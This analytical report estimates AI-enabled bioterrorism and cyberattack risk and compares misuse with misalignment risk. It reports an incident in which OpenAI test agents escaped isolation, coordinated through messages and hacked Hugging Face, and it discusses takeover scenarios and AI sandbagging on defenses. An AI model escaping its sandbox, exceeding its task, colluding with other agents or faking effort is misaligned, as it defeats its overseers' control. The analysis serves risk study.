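Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, thinks the difficulty of the work explains most of this record. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that a weapons program depends on things money can't simply buy, such as how managers organize the work and how people pass on what they know. She finds that problems with these constrained Aum and South Africa's state program, as they did larger programs. Secrecy makes the problems worse because people who have to hide can't freely share knowledge.

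Danzig took a similar view of Aum, saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). This would explain why Aum, with the same money and leaders, failed with bacteria but killed people with sarin.

Others put more weight on luck. CNAS (2011) quotes the columnist David Ignatius, who concluded from Danzig's report that the world is playing Russian roulette with groups like Aum, and that some of the chambers are loaded. Bleek thinks Aum failed as much because of bungling as because the task was difficult, so a later group may do better. When the cult tested one of its products on mice, the mice showed no ill effects, but the cult sprayed it around Tokyo anyway.

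But Bleek also thinks Aum would probably have failed at a later step if it had got past the first one. If so, one lucky break would not have been enough for the cult to cause a catastrophe, and the world was lucky more in who happened to try. Very few groups have had Aum's combination of money, patience and apocalyptic belief. A group with a 10% chance of success fails nine times in ten, so Aum's failure is compatible with a fairly high chance of success for the next group.

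Databases contain more attempts, but most are much less serious. Righetti cites one with 581 attempts by violent groups and individuals to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which 263 succeeded in obtaining something. Among individuals seeking biological agents, 10 of 48 succeeded. He suspects these rates are too high, because a plot that fails early often leaves no trace. Obtaining an agent is also much easier than using it to kill many people.

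### What 50 years without an attack can show

Righetti defines an epidemic as one that kills more than 10,000 people. No terrorist is known to have started one. If the yearly chance of such an attack is p and the years are independent, the chance of none in 50 years is (1 − p)^50.

| Yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic | Chance of none in 50 years |
|---|---|
| 0.15% | 93% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 5% | 8% |
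| 10% | 0.5% |

A quiet half-century is therefore strong evidence against a yearly rate of 10% and fairly strong evidence against 5%. It does little to distinguish a rate of 0.15% from one of 1%, which are Righetti's estimates for lone actors without and with advanced AI. Someone who initially thought these two rates equally likely would put the probability of the lower one at only about 60% after 50 quiet years. The evidence would favor the lower rate by ten to one only after about 270 quiet years.

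The difference matters a great deal, because a rate of 1% means nearly seven times as many expected deaths as 0.15%.

The record counts against the most alarming forecasts. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, recalls that a US commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. If the chance of a deliberate epidemic had been 50% in every five-year period, the chance of going 50 years without one would have been about one in a thousand.

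Missing data weakens the inference a little. Doctors would notice an epidemic that killed 10,000 people but might think it natural, as Oregon's health officials did with a much smaller outbreak. Failed plots are much easier to miss. Righetti reports about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, while some of the experts he consulted thought that more than ten people a year there intend to use it.

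### Whether the old rate still applies

The calculation assumes that the future will be like the past. If a lack of skill stopped people like Aum's members, and AI supplies that skill, then the last 50 years are a poor guide to the risk now. Dynamite brought about a similar change quickly. An estimate of the danger of small, hand-carried bombs based on the years before dynamite went on sale would have been much too low by 1881, when Russian revolutionaries used it to kill Tsar Alexander II.

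Ouagrham-Gormley disagrees that AI will have this effect. In a podcast summarized by George Mason University (2024), she argues that new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. The trial in which mid-2025 models gave novices little clear help in the laboratory is consistent with her view. But she spoke before recent models existed, and Righetti points out that many of the case studies behind the tacit-skill argument date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since then.

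AI might also weaken the organizational barrier by letting one person do work that would otherwise take a group. But good advice helps only people who follow it, and Aum Shinrikyo ignored the results of its own tests on mice.

Synthetic biology offers some evidence for the skeptics. It has been getting easier for decades, yet *From pandemics to preparedness* reports only 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019. If a lack of skill had been the only thing holding people back, attacks should have become noticeably more common. But better methods mostly helped people who already had some training, while the worry about AI is that it will help people who have none.

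No deliberate epidemic has come to light through 2026 either, but this is almost no evidence about whether AI has raised the risk. If AI had raised the yearly chance to 1% at the start of 2025, the chance of two years without such an epidemic would still be 98%, compared with 99.7% at the old rate. Even if the yearly chance had jumped to 20%, it would be 64%. Righetti also cites a finding that lone terrorists spent an average of 1,900 days, or more than five years, between their first preparations and their arrest, so someone who began a plot with the help of a 2026 model might not act until the 2030s.

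Small and failed attacks would be more informative because they are more common. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* estimates that there is about one bioterrorism incident a year, and many of these are hoaxes or threats. If AI tripled that rate, there would be six incidents in two years on average, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be only about 6%. A careful count could therefore detect a change within a few years that would take centuries to show up in the number of epidemics. But the count would depend on police reporting the plots they stop, and Righetti notes that US state and local police don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they prevent.

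## Numerical models of misuse risk and what moves them

The historical record can't show whether the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is 0.15% or 1%. Modelers therefore break an attack into parts, estimate each part and multiply the estimates. Some parts are easy to estimate, such as how many people have a biology doctorate. Estimates of others, such as how many of those people would want to start an epidemic, are close to guesswork.

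### Righetti's model of lone actors

Righetti considers an individual or very small group that makes a known virus and releases it. The estimate is the product of six numbers:

1. how many people have the education and money to try
2. the share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory
3. the share of those who could also manage the rest, such as setting up a laboratory and avoiding the police
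4. the share who try in a given year
5. the chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people
6. the average number of deaths if it does

The first four differ between three groups. In the table, an arrow shows a change that AI coaching would bring.

| | People with doctorates in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
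| Could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Of those, could manage the rest | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Share of the total risk without AI coaching | 76% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of the total risk with it | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The last two rows come from multiplying the rows above them. Righetti's own simulations give baseline shares nearer 70%, 20% and 10%.

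The coaching scenario describes a future AI that passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it lets an extra 10% of graduates make a flu virus within three months. Judges also rate the attack plans that graduates write with its help as satisfactory on average. The 2025 trial with novices found no clear gain of the kind the first test requires.

Righetti considers the evidence good for the number of people, which comes from degree statistics, and for deaths per epidemic, which come from the history of natural pandemics. He considers it weak for laboratory success, intent and the chance that an outbreak takes off. For intent, he compared several rough guides. Past terrorism cases suggested about 0.01 attempts a year per million graduates, and publicly known plots against US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. Some surveyed forecasters gave figures as high as 100 per million, but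 he suspected they had misread the question.

The summary tables label the third number as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", but the detailed estimates define it as the share who succeed. The totals fit the second definition. Treating 65%, 26% and 26% as success rates gives about 97,000 people worldwide who could carry out such an attack today, close to Righetti's figure of 89,000, while treating them as failure rates gives over 230,000.

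Righetti leaves this row unchanged even though AI would coach people in planning. He reasons that the few graduates who can make a virus without AI are unusually capable, and so better than most at the other tasks too. AI would add less capable people to this group but also help them plan, and he assumes that these two effects roughly cancel out.

Without AI coaching, people with doctorates account for most of the risk, although they are by far the smallest group. They are 20 times as likely as graduates to succeed in the laboratory and 10 times as likely to try. Coaching doubles their success rate, but it multiplies graduates' success rate by 11 and everyone else's by 20. As a result, nearly 90% of the risk that coaching adds comes from people without such a doctorate.

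The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Much of this increase depends on Righetti's assumption that people without doctorates would be twice as willing to try if they knew that AI would help. Without that assumption, better laboratory skills alone would raise the yearly chance to about 0.7%, based on the table's figures. The assumption is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it.

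The figures in the table don't reproduce Righetti's headline estimates of 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI coaching and 14,000 with it. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average comes to 3,750 deaths, not 2,000. The figures differ because the headline estimates are medians from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each number at random from its plausible range, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. A few very high results raise an average much more than a median. If the possible totals were 100, 2,000 and 50,000 deaths, the median would be 2,000 and the average more than 17,000.

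The average is a better measure of expected deaths than the median, because it gives the worst possibilities their full weight. Righetti's 90% range with AI coaching runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the results follow a log-normal distribution, as he often assumes for his inputs, their average is about 58,000, or four times the median. The baseline average would be about 8,000, so AI coaching would add about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. At Righetti's $8.75 million per life, the value of preventing those added deaths would rise from about $100 billion a year to over $400 billion. But this higher figure depends heavily on the upper end of ranges that are partly guesses.

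In a second scenario, a stronger AI also helps find new viruses that could cause a pandemic. The chance that a release starts an epidemic rises from 20% to 30%, and the average death toll rises from 2.5 million to 10 million. The yearly chance of an epidemic goes up only slightly, to 1.3%, but the median estimate of deaths reaches 52,000 a year.

Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, to enter their own numbers. Their median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1% without AI coaching and 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of deaths was 2,000 without it and 8,000 with it. Their answers provide weaker support because they had already read a draft containing his reasoning. They also disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

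### How long attackers keep trying

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* calculates uplift by averaging over the amounts of time that attackers invest. This matters because attackers are likely to vary in how long they persist. Righetti estimates that of the people who spend at least a month on an attack, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. He based these estimates mainly on terrorism cases and a survey, and checked them against data on dieting, gym membership and New Year's resolutions.

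In the same survey, the median answers for a graduate's chance of making the virus were 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. The next table combines the two sets of figures and assumes that nobody succeeds in under three months. It also includes two hypothetical AI systems, one that doubles the chance of success for people who work for a year and one that lets people achieve in three months what now takes a year.

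| Attacker gives up after | Share of attackers | No AI | AI that doubles success after a year | AI that saves nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 68% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 7% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 7% |
| A year or more | 8% | 7% | 14% | 7% |
| **Average success** | | **1.0%** | **1.5%** | **2.2%** |

The uplift is about 0.6 percentage points for the first system and 1.3 for the second. So an AI that speeds up learning may add more risk than one that only makes determined people more successful, because few attackers are determined. Righetti similarly concludes that, to make a large difference, an AI would have to help people who now give up after three to six months.

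This also suggests that his coaching scenario may be too pessimistic. It adds the full ten-point gain from a three-month trial to the graduates' success rate. But trial participants have reasons to stay, while he estimates that only a third of attackers would last that long. If only that third gained the ten points, the average gain would be about three points, and the yearly chance of an epidemic in the rounded version of the model would fall from 1.1% to 0.7%. The scenario would be right if AI also persuaded more attackers to keep going, or helped the most persistent ones much more than the trial showed.

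### What surveyed experts expect

Another approach is to ask people to estimate the overall risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems.

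Most participants in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the researchers then ran the test and found that existing models had already passed. Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was already about five times the baseline.

The experts' answers probably don't measure the effect of each capability precisely. The median expert gave a slightly lower risk, 1.25%, for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus than for one in which AI got a good test score, even though the first ability would be much more dangerous. Some experts may have treated the test score as a sign that AI was improving faster than they had thought.

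In the scenario where half of non-experts could make the virus, the experts' median risk estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if companies kept their best models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI adds. Because the experts judged the measures as a package that included closed weights, their estimates don't show how well jailbreak protection would work if a capable open-weight model were available. DNA screening would still hinder an attacker who used such a model.

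### What forecasters learned from the laboratory trial

A later survey tested whether experts could predict a result before researchers measured it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of participants in the 2025 trial with novices would complete the three core tasks.

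| | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the furthest off. They may have forgotten how hard these tasks are for a beginner, although the group was so small that chance could explain some of the difference. Even the superforecasters expected AI to double the success rate.

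Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. This small change makes sense if the forecasters thought novices with AI accounted for little of the risk. The definition also covers laboratory accidents, and a trial of novices provides no evidence about those.

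Parry and colleagues also asked people how their risk estimates would change if a later trial found much larger effects. If 25% of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%.

These answers suggest how much of the risk the forecasters attribute to novices. If novices account for a share n of the risk, and their part grows in proportion to their success in the laboratory, then making them five times as successful multiplies the total risk by 1 + 4n, and making them ten times as successful multiplies it by 1 + 9n. The rise from 0.3% to 0.7% in the first case implies that n is about 33%, and the rise from 0.3% to 1.3% in the second implies about 37%. In Righetti's baseline, people without a biology doctorate account for 24% to 30% of the risk from lone actors. The agreement is only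 rough, because the surveys also count accidents and attacks by larger groups, but both approaches imply that novices now cause a minority of the risk and could later cause most of it.

The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right, the added risk will stay small for years. But forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on written tests. Having just overestimated how much AI would help with laboratory work, they may now be underestimating how quickly that help will improve.

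### A guess of 100,000 deaths a year

In 2025 an AI safety researcher made a much higher estimate than Righetti's headline figure, guessing that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. The researcher started from COVID-19's death toll of around 30 million and the idea that such open-weight models might raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.

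A 0.1% added chance of 30 million deaths works out to only 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an added chance of about 0.33 percentage points, or a larger average toll. The researcher's guess rests partly on the possibility of pandemics far worse than COVID-19, and partly on the idea that one well-publicized attack could inspire others. The researcher called the guess quite uncertain and said it depends greatly on how many would-be attackers are at least slightly competent.

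Critics attacked the guess from both directions. One pointed out that a contest Schneier ran produced plenty of ideas for how terrorists could do great damage cheaply, but few real terrorists seem to try to maximize damage this way. The researcher agreed that the shortage of capable terrorists reduces the risk, but thought it hard to be confident that there wouldn't be a few slightly competent attempts, which would be enough to justify such low probabilities. Another critic thought an increase of 0.1 points was too small. A third compared the guess with deaths from natural epidemics, which killed about 0.03% of the world's population a year on average between 1900 and 2023. That rate would be 2.4 million people a year today, so another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of about 4%.

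This guess is closer to Righetti's estimate than it looks from the headline figures. In his model, AI coaching adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people on average, or roughly 22,000 expected deaths a year. The researcher's starting figures give 30,000, from a chance about a ninth as large and a death toll 12 times as large. Righetti and the researcher disagree more about the kind of epidemic an amateur could cause than about the average harm.

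Estimates also depend on what other models are already available. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, the same researcher guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths. The figure is lower partly because other developers were already publishing models of similar ability, and partly because gpt-oss probably didn't reach the dangerous level.

### A model of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues measure harm in dollars, since most cyberattacks cause financial losses rather than deaths. Each of their nine models combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. One covers moderately skilled criminals who hold small companies' data to ransom.

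The chance of success, one of the four factors in each model, is calculated by multiplying the attacker's chances of completing each stage of an attack, such as getting into the network, moving through it and stealing data. This assumes that the attacker must complete every stage. Most of the baseline figures come from a time before criminals used AI widely.

Murray and colleagues then link each factor to AI's performance on one of two tests. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. Experts estimated, for example, how many attackers there would be if AI could solve a particular task. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates per expert. After discussing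 their differences, the experts made their estimates again. This took so long that the nine human experts covered only the ransomware model, and a language model simulating five experts made the estimates for the other risk models.

The results go into a Monte Carlo simulation that takes all the factors for each run from the same expert, because mixing experts' answers would produce combinations that none of them believes. Suppose one expert expects 1,000 successful attacks costing $10,000 each and another expects 10 costing $1 million each. Both predict losses of $10 million. Mixing their answers at random would sometimes combine 1,000 attacks with $1 million each, for a loss of $1 billion, and raise the average to about $255 million.

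Murray and colleagues assumed that all the attackers in a model had full access to the best AI, so the results are useful for comparing attacks but not for estimating how much difference it makes if a developer publishes an AI's weights. AI from late 2025 raised estimated losses in seven of the nine models, and AI that could solve every task on both tests raised them much further. The second case may be closer to the present, because AI has become much better at hacking since late 2025. AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code and doing the final damage.

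On the ransomware model, the human experts predicted much larger increases than the imaginary experts did, in places more than ten times as large. Their probability estimates differed by only 6% on average, but the imaginary experts' estimates of damage and the numbers of attackers and attempts were up to 70% lower. The other eight models rely on the imaginary experts, so they may understate the risk. Alternatively, the human experts may have overestimated it, since only nine of the 43 whom Murray and colleagues approached agreed to take part, and those nine may worry more than most.

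### How much the estimates differ

The biological estimates look similar when only the central figures are compared:

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance without added AI help | Yearly chance with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone actor causes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Righetti's reviewers | Same | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
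| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 experts | People cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches top virologists on the test |
| Parry and colleagues, first survey | People cause an outbreak with 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% (middle half of answers 0.005% to 1%) | 0.7% if novices with AI are five times as successful |

The central figures in each column differ by a factor of about three. Within a single estimate, the upper end is usually 30 to 100 times the lower end. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, even the middle half of the answers covers a 200-fold range. The uncertainty about the baseline is therefore much larger than the expected effect of AI, which is a factor of about two to seven.

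The closeness of the central figures is weaker evidence than it seems. Righetti used the 2025 survey as one of his inputs and chose his superforecasters from among its participants, and his reviewers saw his draft before giving their numbers. The estimates also cover different events. The surveys include accidents and attacks by organized groups, which makes their event more likely than Righetti's, but their death threshold is ten times as high, which makes it less likely.

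### Which numbers matter most

The sensitivity analysis in the table below shows how much the result of Righetti's baseline changes when one input at a time moves from the bottom to the top of its 90% range, for all three groups together, while the others stay at their central values. Multiplying the central values gives about 3,800 deaths a year.

| Number changed | Deaths a year at the low end | Deaths a year at the high end | High end divided by low end |
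|---|---|---|---|
| Share who try | 400 | 41,000 | 100 |
| Deaths per epidemic | 150 | 15,000 | 100 |
| Laboratory success | 800 | 11,000 | 13 |
| Number of people able to afford it | 1,200 | 9,600 | 8 |
| Chance that the outbreak takes off | 1,900 | 7,700 | 4 |
| Success with everything else | 2,200 | 7,000 | 3 |

The share who try and the deaths per epidemic matter far more than the rest. Better evidence about intent would therefore narrow the estimate the most. Righetti expects this to be one of the hardest things to learn, though governments may have private data on it. The estimate of deaths per epidemic depends mainly on how one counts the worst pandemics. The studies he reviewed mostly imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 and 1.1 million.

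Uncertainty about intent has much less effect on the factor by which AI multiplies the risk. If everyone were ten times as likely to try, deaths would rise tenfold both with and without AI coaching, and coaching would still multiply the risk by about seven. Someone who thinks attackers are extremely rare can therefore accept Righetti's estimate of the effect of AI and still consider the danger small. Disputing the sevenfold increase would require an argument about laboratory skill, or about whether AI would make more people willing to try.

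The table also doesn't show the effect of changing two numbers together. Righetti found that raising the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% by itself left estimated deaths below 10,000 a year. Assuming instead that one in a million graduates try, about 33 times his estimate, left them below 33,000. Making both changes pushed them above 100,000.

The least certain numbers in the cyberattack models are also those for the attackers and the damage they do. Testing an AI model on simulated networks improves the estimates of how likely attacks are to succeed, but it reveals little about how many criminals would use the model or how much money their victims would lose.

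## How the same assumptions change estimates of misalignment risk

An estimate of misalignment risk can multiply the same four factors as an estimate of misuse risk, with AI systems in place of people: the number of systems that could do serious damage, the share that act against people's wishes, the chance that they get past defenses, and the harm if they do. The share that act against people's wishes depends on how developers train and supervise the systems, and has little to do with how many people want mass death. But the chance of success and the harm depend largely on the same unpatched software, slow vaccines and unfiltered air that help a human attacker. Someone who raises their estimate of misuse risk because attacking is easy should therefore usually raise their estimate of misalignment risk too.

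An AI system might also attack when a person would not. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, points out that a system expecting its developer to shut it down could reasonably gamble on a small chance of success, because it has little to lose. It might also misjudge its chances. The first attempts may therefore come from systems too weak to win, and defenses that stop human attackers could stop those systems too.

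### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest case so far of an AI attack without a malicious human is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a hacking test in which AI agents had to attack software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet, and it used weaker safeguards than in its public products.

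The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on a task even when it looked impossible. They got around the isolation, left messages for one another on a shared server, and started looking for answers outside the company. About 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages came from the unsolved 198. Starting on July 11, they broke into Hugging Face using leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws, much as a human intruder might. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

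Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they had read that the test also checked how an agent found the answer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores. The agents' written reasoning shows that some noticed they were exceeding their task. One hesitated to harm a real company's systems, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others refused to take part.

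The incident shows that an AI system can carry out an intrusion that no person wants. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will seek power, because OpenAI had given the agents a hacking task and reduced their safeguards. Much of the account also comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Still, Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

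OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These safeguards help only where someone uses them, and OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

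### What happens to misuse's share of the total

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe over some period is 2% from misuse and 8% from misalignment. Misuse is then 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20% of the total. The table shows how that share changes if attacking is easier than people thought.

| Illustrative case | Misuse | Misalignment | Total | Misuse's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 8% | 10% | 20% |
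| Both double | 4% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
| Misuse doubles, misalignment rises by a quarter | 4% | 10% | 14% | 29% |
| Misuse doubles, misalignment stays the same | 4% | 8% | 12% | 33% |

If misuse risk and misalignment risk both double, there is more reason to worry about each but no new reason to move staff from one to the other. Each risk's share of the total changes only if offense dominance affects one more than the other.

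Weaker defenses might raise misalignment risk less than misuse risk, because a very capable AI system could probably succeed anyway. If it would beat strong defenses 80% of the time, weaker defenses can raise its success rate by at most a quarter, to 100%, while an amateur's 5% success rate could rise by a much larger factor. But Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat people by outnumbering them and gathering more resources. Those systems would have more trouble with good defenses, so their chance of success would depend more on the offense-defense balance.

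The shares also don't show which work reduces risk the most. In the starting example, halving only misuse risk would lower the total from 10% to 9%, halving only misalignment risk would lower it to 6%, and halving both would lower it to 5%. Respirators and quick security fixes could reduce both risks, because they work whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

### Whether trustworthy AI systems could hold off hostile ones

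Most AI systems might do what people want while a few don't. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered a world where unaligned AI controls 1% of resources and people control the other 99%. If the people form 99 groups, each as effective as the unaligned AI, each group should gain as much influence as the AI does, so people would end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-term future.

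The argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption that whatever strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one. Christiano borrowed the name from game theory, where a player can sometimes be sure of not losing because they could copy any winning strategy their opponent had. He doubts that the assumption is strictly true but thinks it is close enough to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

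The most important, in his view, is that people may not know how to build AI systems that share their aims. They would then have no AI they could trust to copy the strategy. He also notes that an AI that doesn't care about human life could threaten to release a plague, while people couldn't make an equivalent threat against it. A group with 1% of resources could demand half of everything by threatening to destroy the world. People also have other things to spend money on. If an AI with 1% of resources put all of them into gaining influence and people put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI's share of influence would be about 9%, not 1%.

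Offense dominance makes the threats more believable. Copying a rival's strategy works for earning money or building factories, but being able to release a pathogen doesn't protect a group from someone else's. So in a field that strongly favors attackers, a small minority of misaligned systems could cause a catastrophe even if people had solved most of the alignment problem. Christiano adds that a majority can often stop a minority instead of copying it, but only if the majority notices the danger in time.

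Systems that defend people may also have to follow rules that a hostile system can ignore. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that a defensive AI would have to stay within the law because its owners would be liable for what it did. It might not be allowed, for example, to break into a stranger's computer to stop a hostile system running there.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a similar danger in a world where every AI system obeys its owner. If systems that could rapidly improve themselves spread widely, the first owner to order an attack would probably win, and one vicious owner would be enough to start an attack. This would be misuse by the definitions used here. The danger depends on whether one owner could build a decisive lead in secret.

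Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if every AI system improves at the same exponential rate, their relative power stays the same. If the growth rate itself keeps rising, a small lead gets larger. For example, if capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes a system about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the doubling time shrinks to one month, the same lead makes it eight times as capable.

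### Buterin's case that defenses could stop a hostile AI

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, includes an ending in which a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, using engineered diseases that spread quietly and then drones to find the survivors. Buterin replied in July 2025 with an essay that Kokotajlo reposted, with comments, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). Buterin accepts much of the scenario for the sake of argument but doubts that the AI could kill people so easily. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though it also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029.

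He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, telling people within hours that they are infected could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce R, the number of new infections per case, by a factor of 18. A disease about as contagious as measles, with an R of 15, would fall to about 0.8 and die out. This would require very wide coverage, because if the measures reached only the places where half of infections happen, R would fall only to about 8.

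Buterin is also optimistic about cybersecurity, because developers could use the best flaw-finding AI on their own code before releasing it. His evidence for a long decline in bugs comes from a survey that an AI tool compiled. The backlog of unfixed flaws in 2026 also suggests that defenders could take a long time to win. He thinks defenses would help even if they only made an attack likely to fail in part, because an AI that already held a powerful position might not risk one. Such defenses would discourage an AI with much to lose more than one that expected its developer to delete it.

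The most serious objection came from a commenter, Abram Demski, who argued that the AI systems could fail to invent the defenses that would stop them, or produce poor versions. In the scenario, the defenses would also come from AI, and the best systems would all be allied. More companies might not help, because they would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. Kokotajlo agreed that a misaligned AI could get away with neglecting a few important defenses while making a show of working on others. Another commenter, Tom Davidson, thought people might catch this by asking human experts to list promising defenses and checking what the AI had left out.

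They also disagreed about whether several misaligned systems would cooperate. Lukas Finnveden expected the systems to overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one system might do better by informing on the others in exchange for a share, though Finnveden doubted that people would credibly offer a large share. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, and that there would be more time to build defenses if powerful AI took longer to arrive.

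Buterin's defenses therefore help most if at least one powerful AI system is trustworthy, or if people build the defenses before AI systems do most of the research. For example, air filters already in place will still work if the next generation of AI is hostile.

### Why proliferation is different

Offense dominance tends to raise both misuse risk and misalignment risk. Proliferation raises misuse risk by adding attackers, but its effect on misalignment risk is less clear. It could raise that risk too, because more developers and users would run powerful systems, some of them carelessly, and because nobody can recall a rogue system that has copied itself widely.

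But Buterin thinks the spread of AI can also help keep one system from getting so far ahead that nobody else can defend against it. He therefore considers hostility to open models riskier, although he doesn't think developers should speed up the most advanced AI just because they publish it. Kokotajlo disagreed with much of Buterin's essay but agreed with him about open models. Open weights also give defenders tools and let outside safety researchers modify a model and study its internal workings.

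The total risk can therefore fall even when misuse risk rises. Suppose in the earlier illustration that wider access increased misuse risk from 2% to 3% and cut misalignment risk from 8% to 6%. The total would fall from 10% to 9%, while misuse's share of it would rise from a fifth to a third. If misuse risk instead rose to 6% and misalignment risk fell only to 7%, the total would rise to 13%. Whether open models raise or lower the total depends on the size of both changes, so an argument that considers only one of the two risks can't settle the question.

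### Comparing 100,000 deaths a year with AI takeover

The AI safety researcher who guessed that dangerous open-weight models would cause about 100,000 extra deaths a year made this kind of comparison in 2025. The researcher put the chance of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, at roughly 30%. They put the expected fatalities from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of the world's population, or about 1.6 billion people.

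Ten years of misuse at 100,000 deaths a year would kill a million people, about 0.06% of 1.6 billion. So if publishing the models reduced the larger toll by even one part in 1,000, it would save more lives than the misuse would take. The researcher thought it probably would, by helping safety research outside the AI companies and making the public more aware of what AI can do. But the researcher called this benefit uncertain and wouldn't campaign for open release.

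Even without the later dangers, the researcher would consider open release harmful. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, so open weights would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to economic output to offset this. The researcher doubted that they would.

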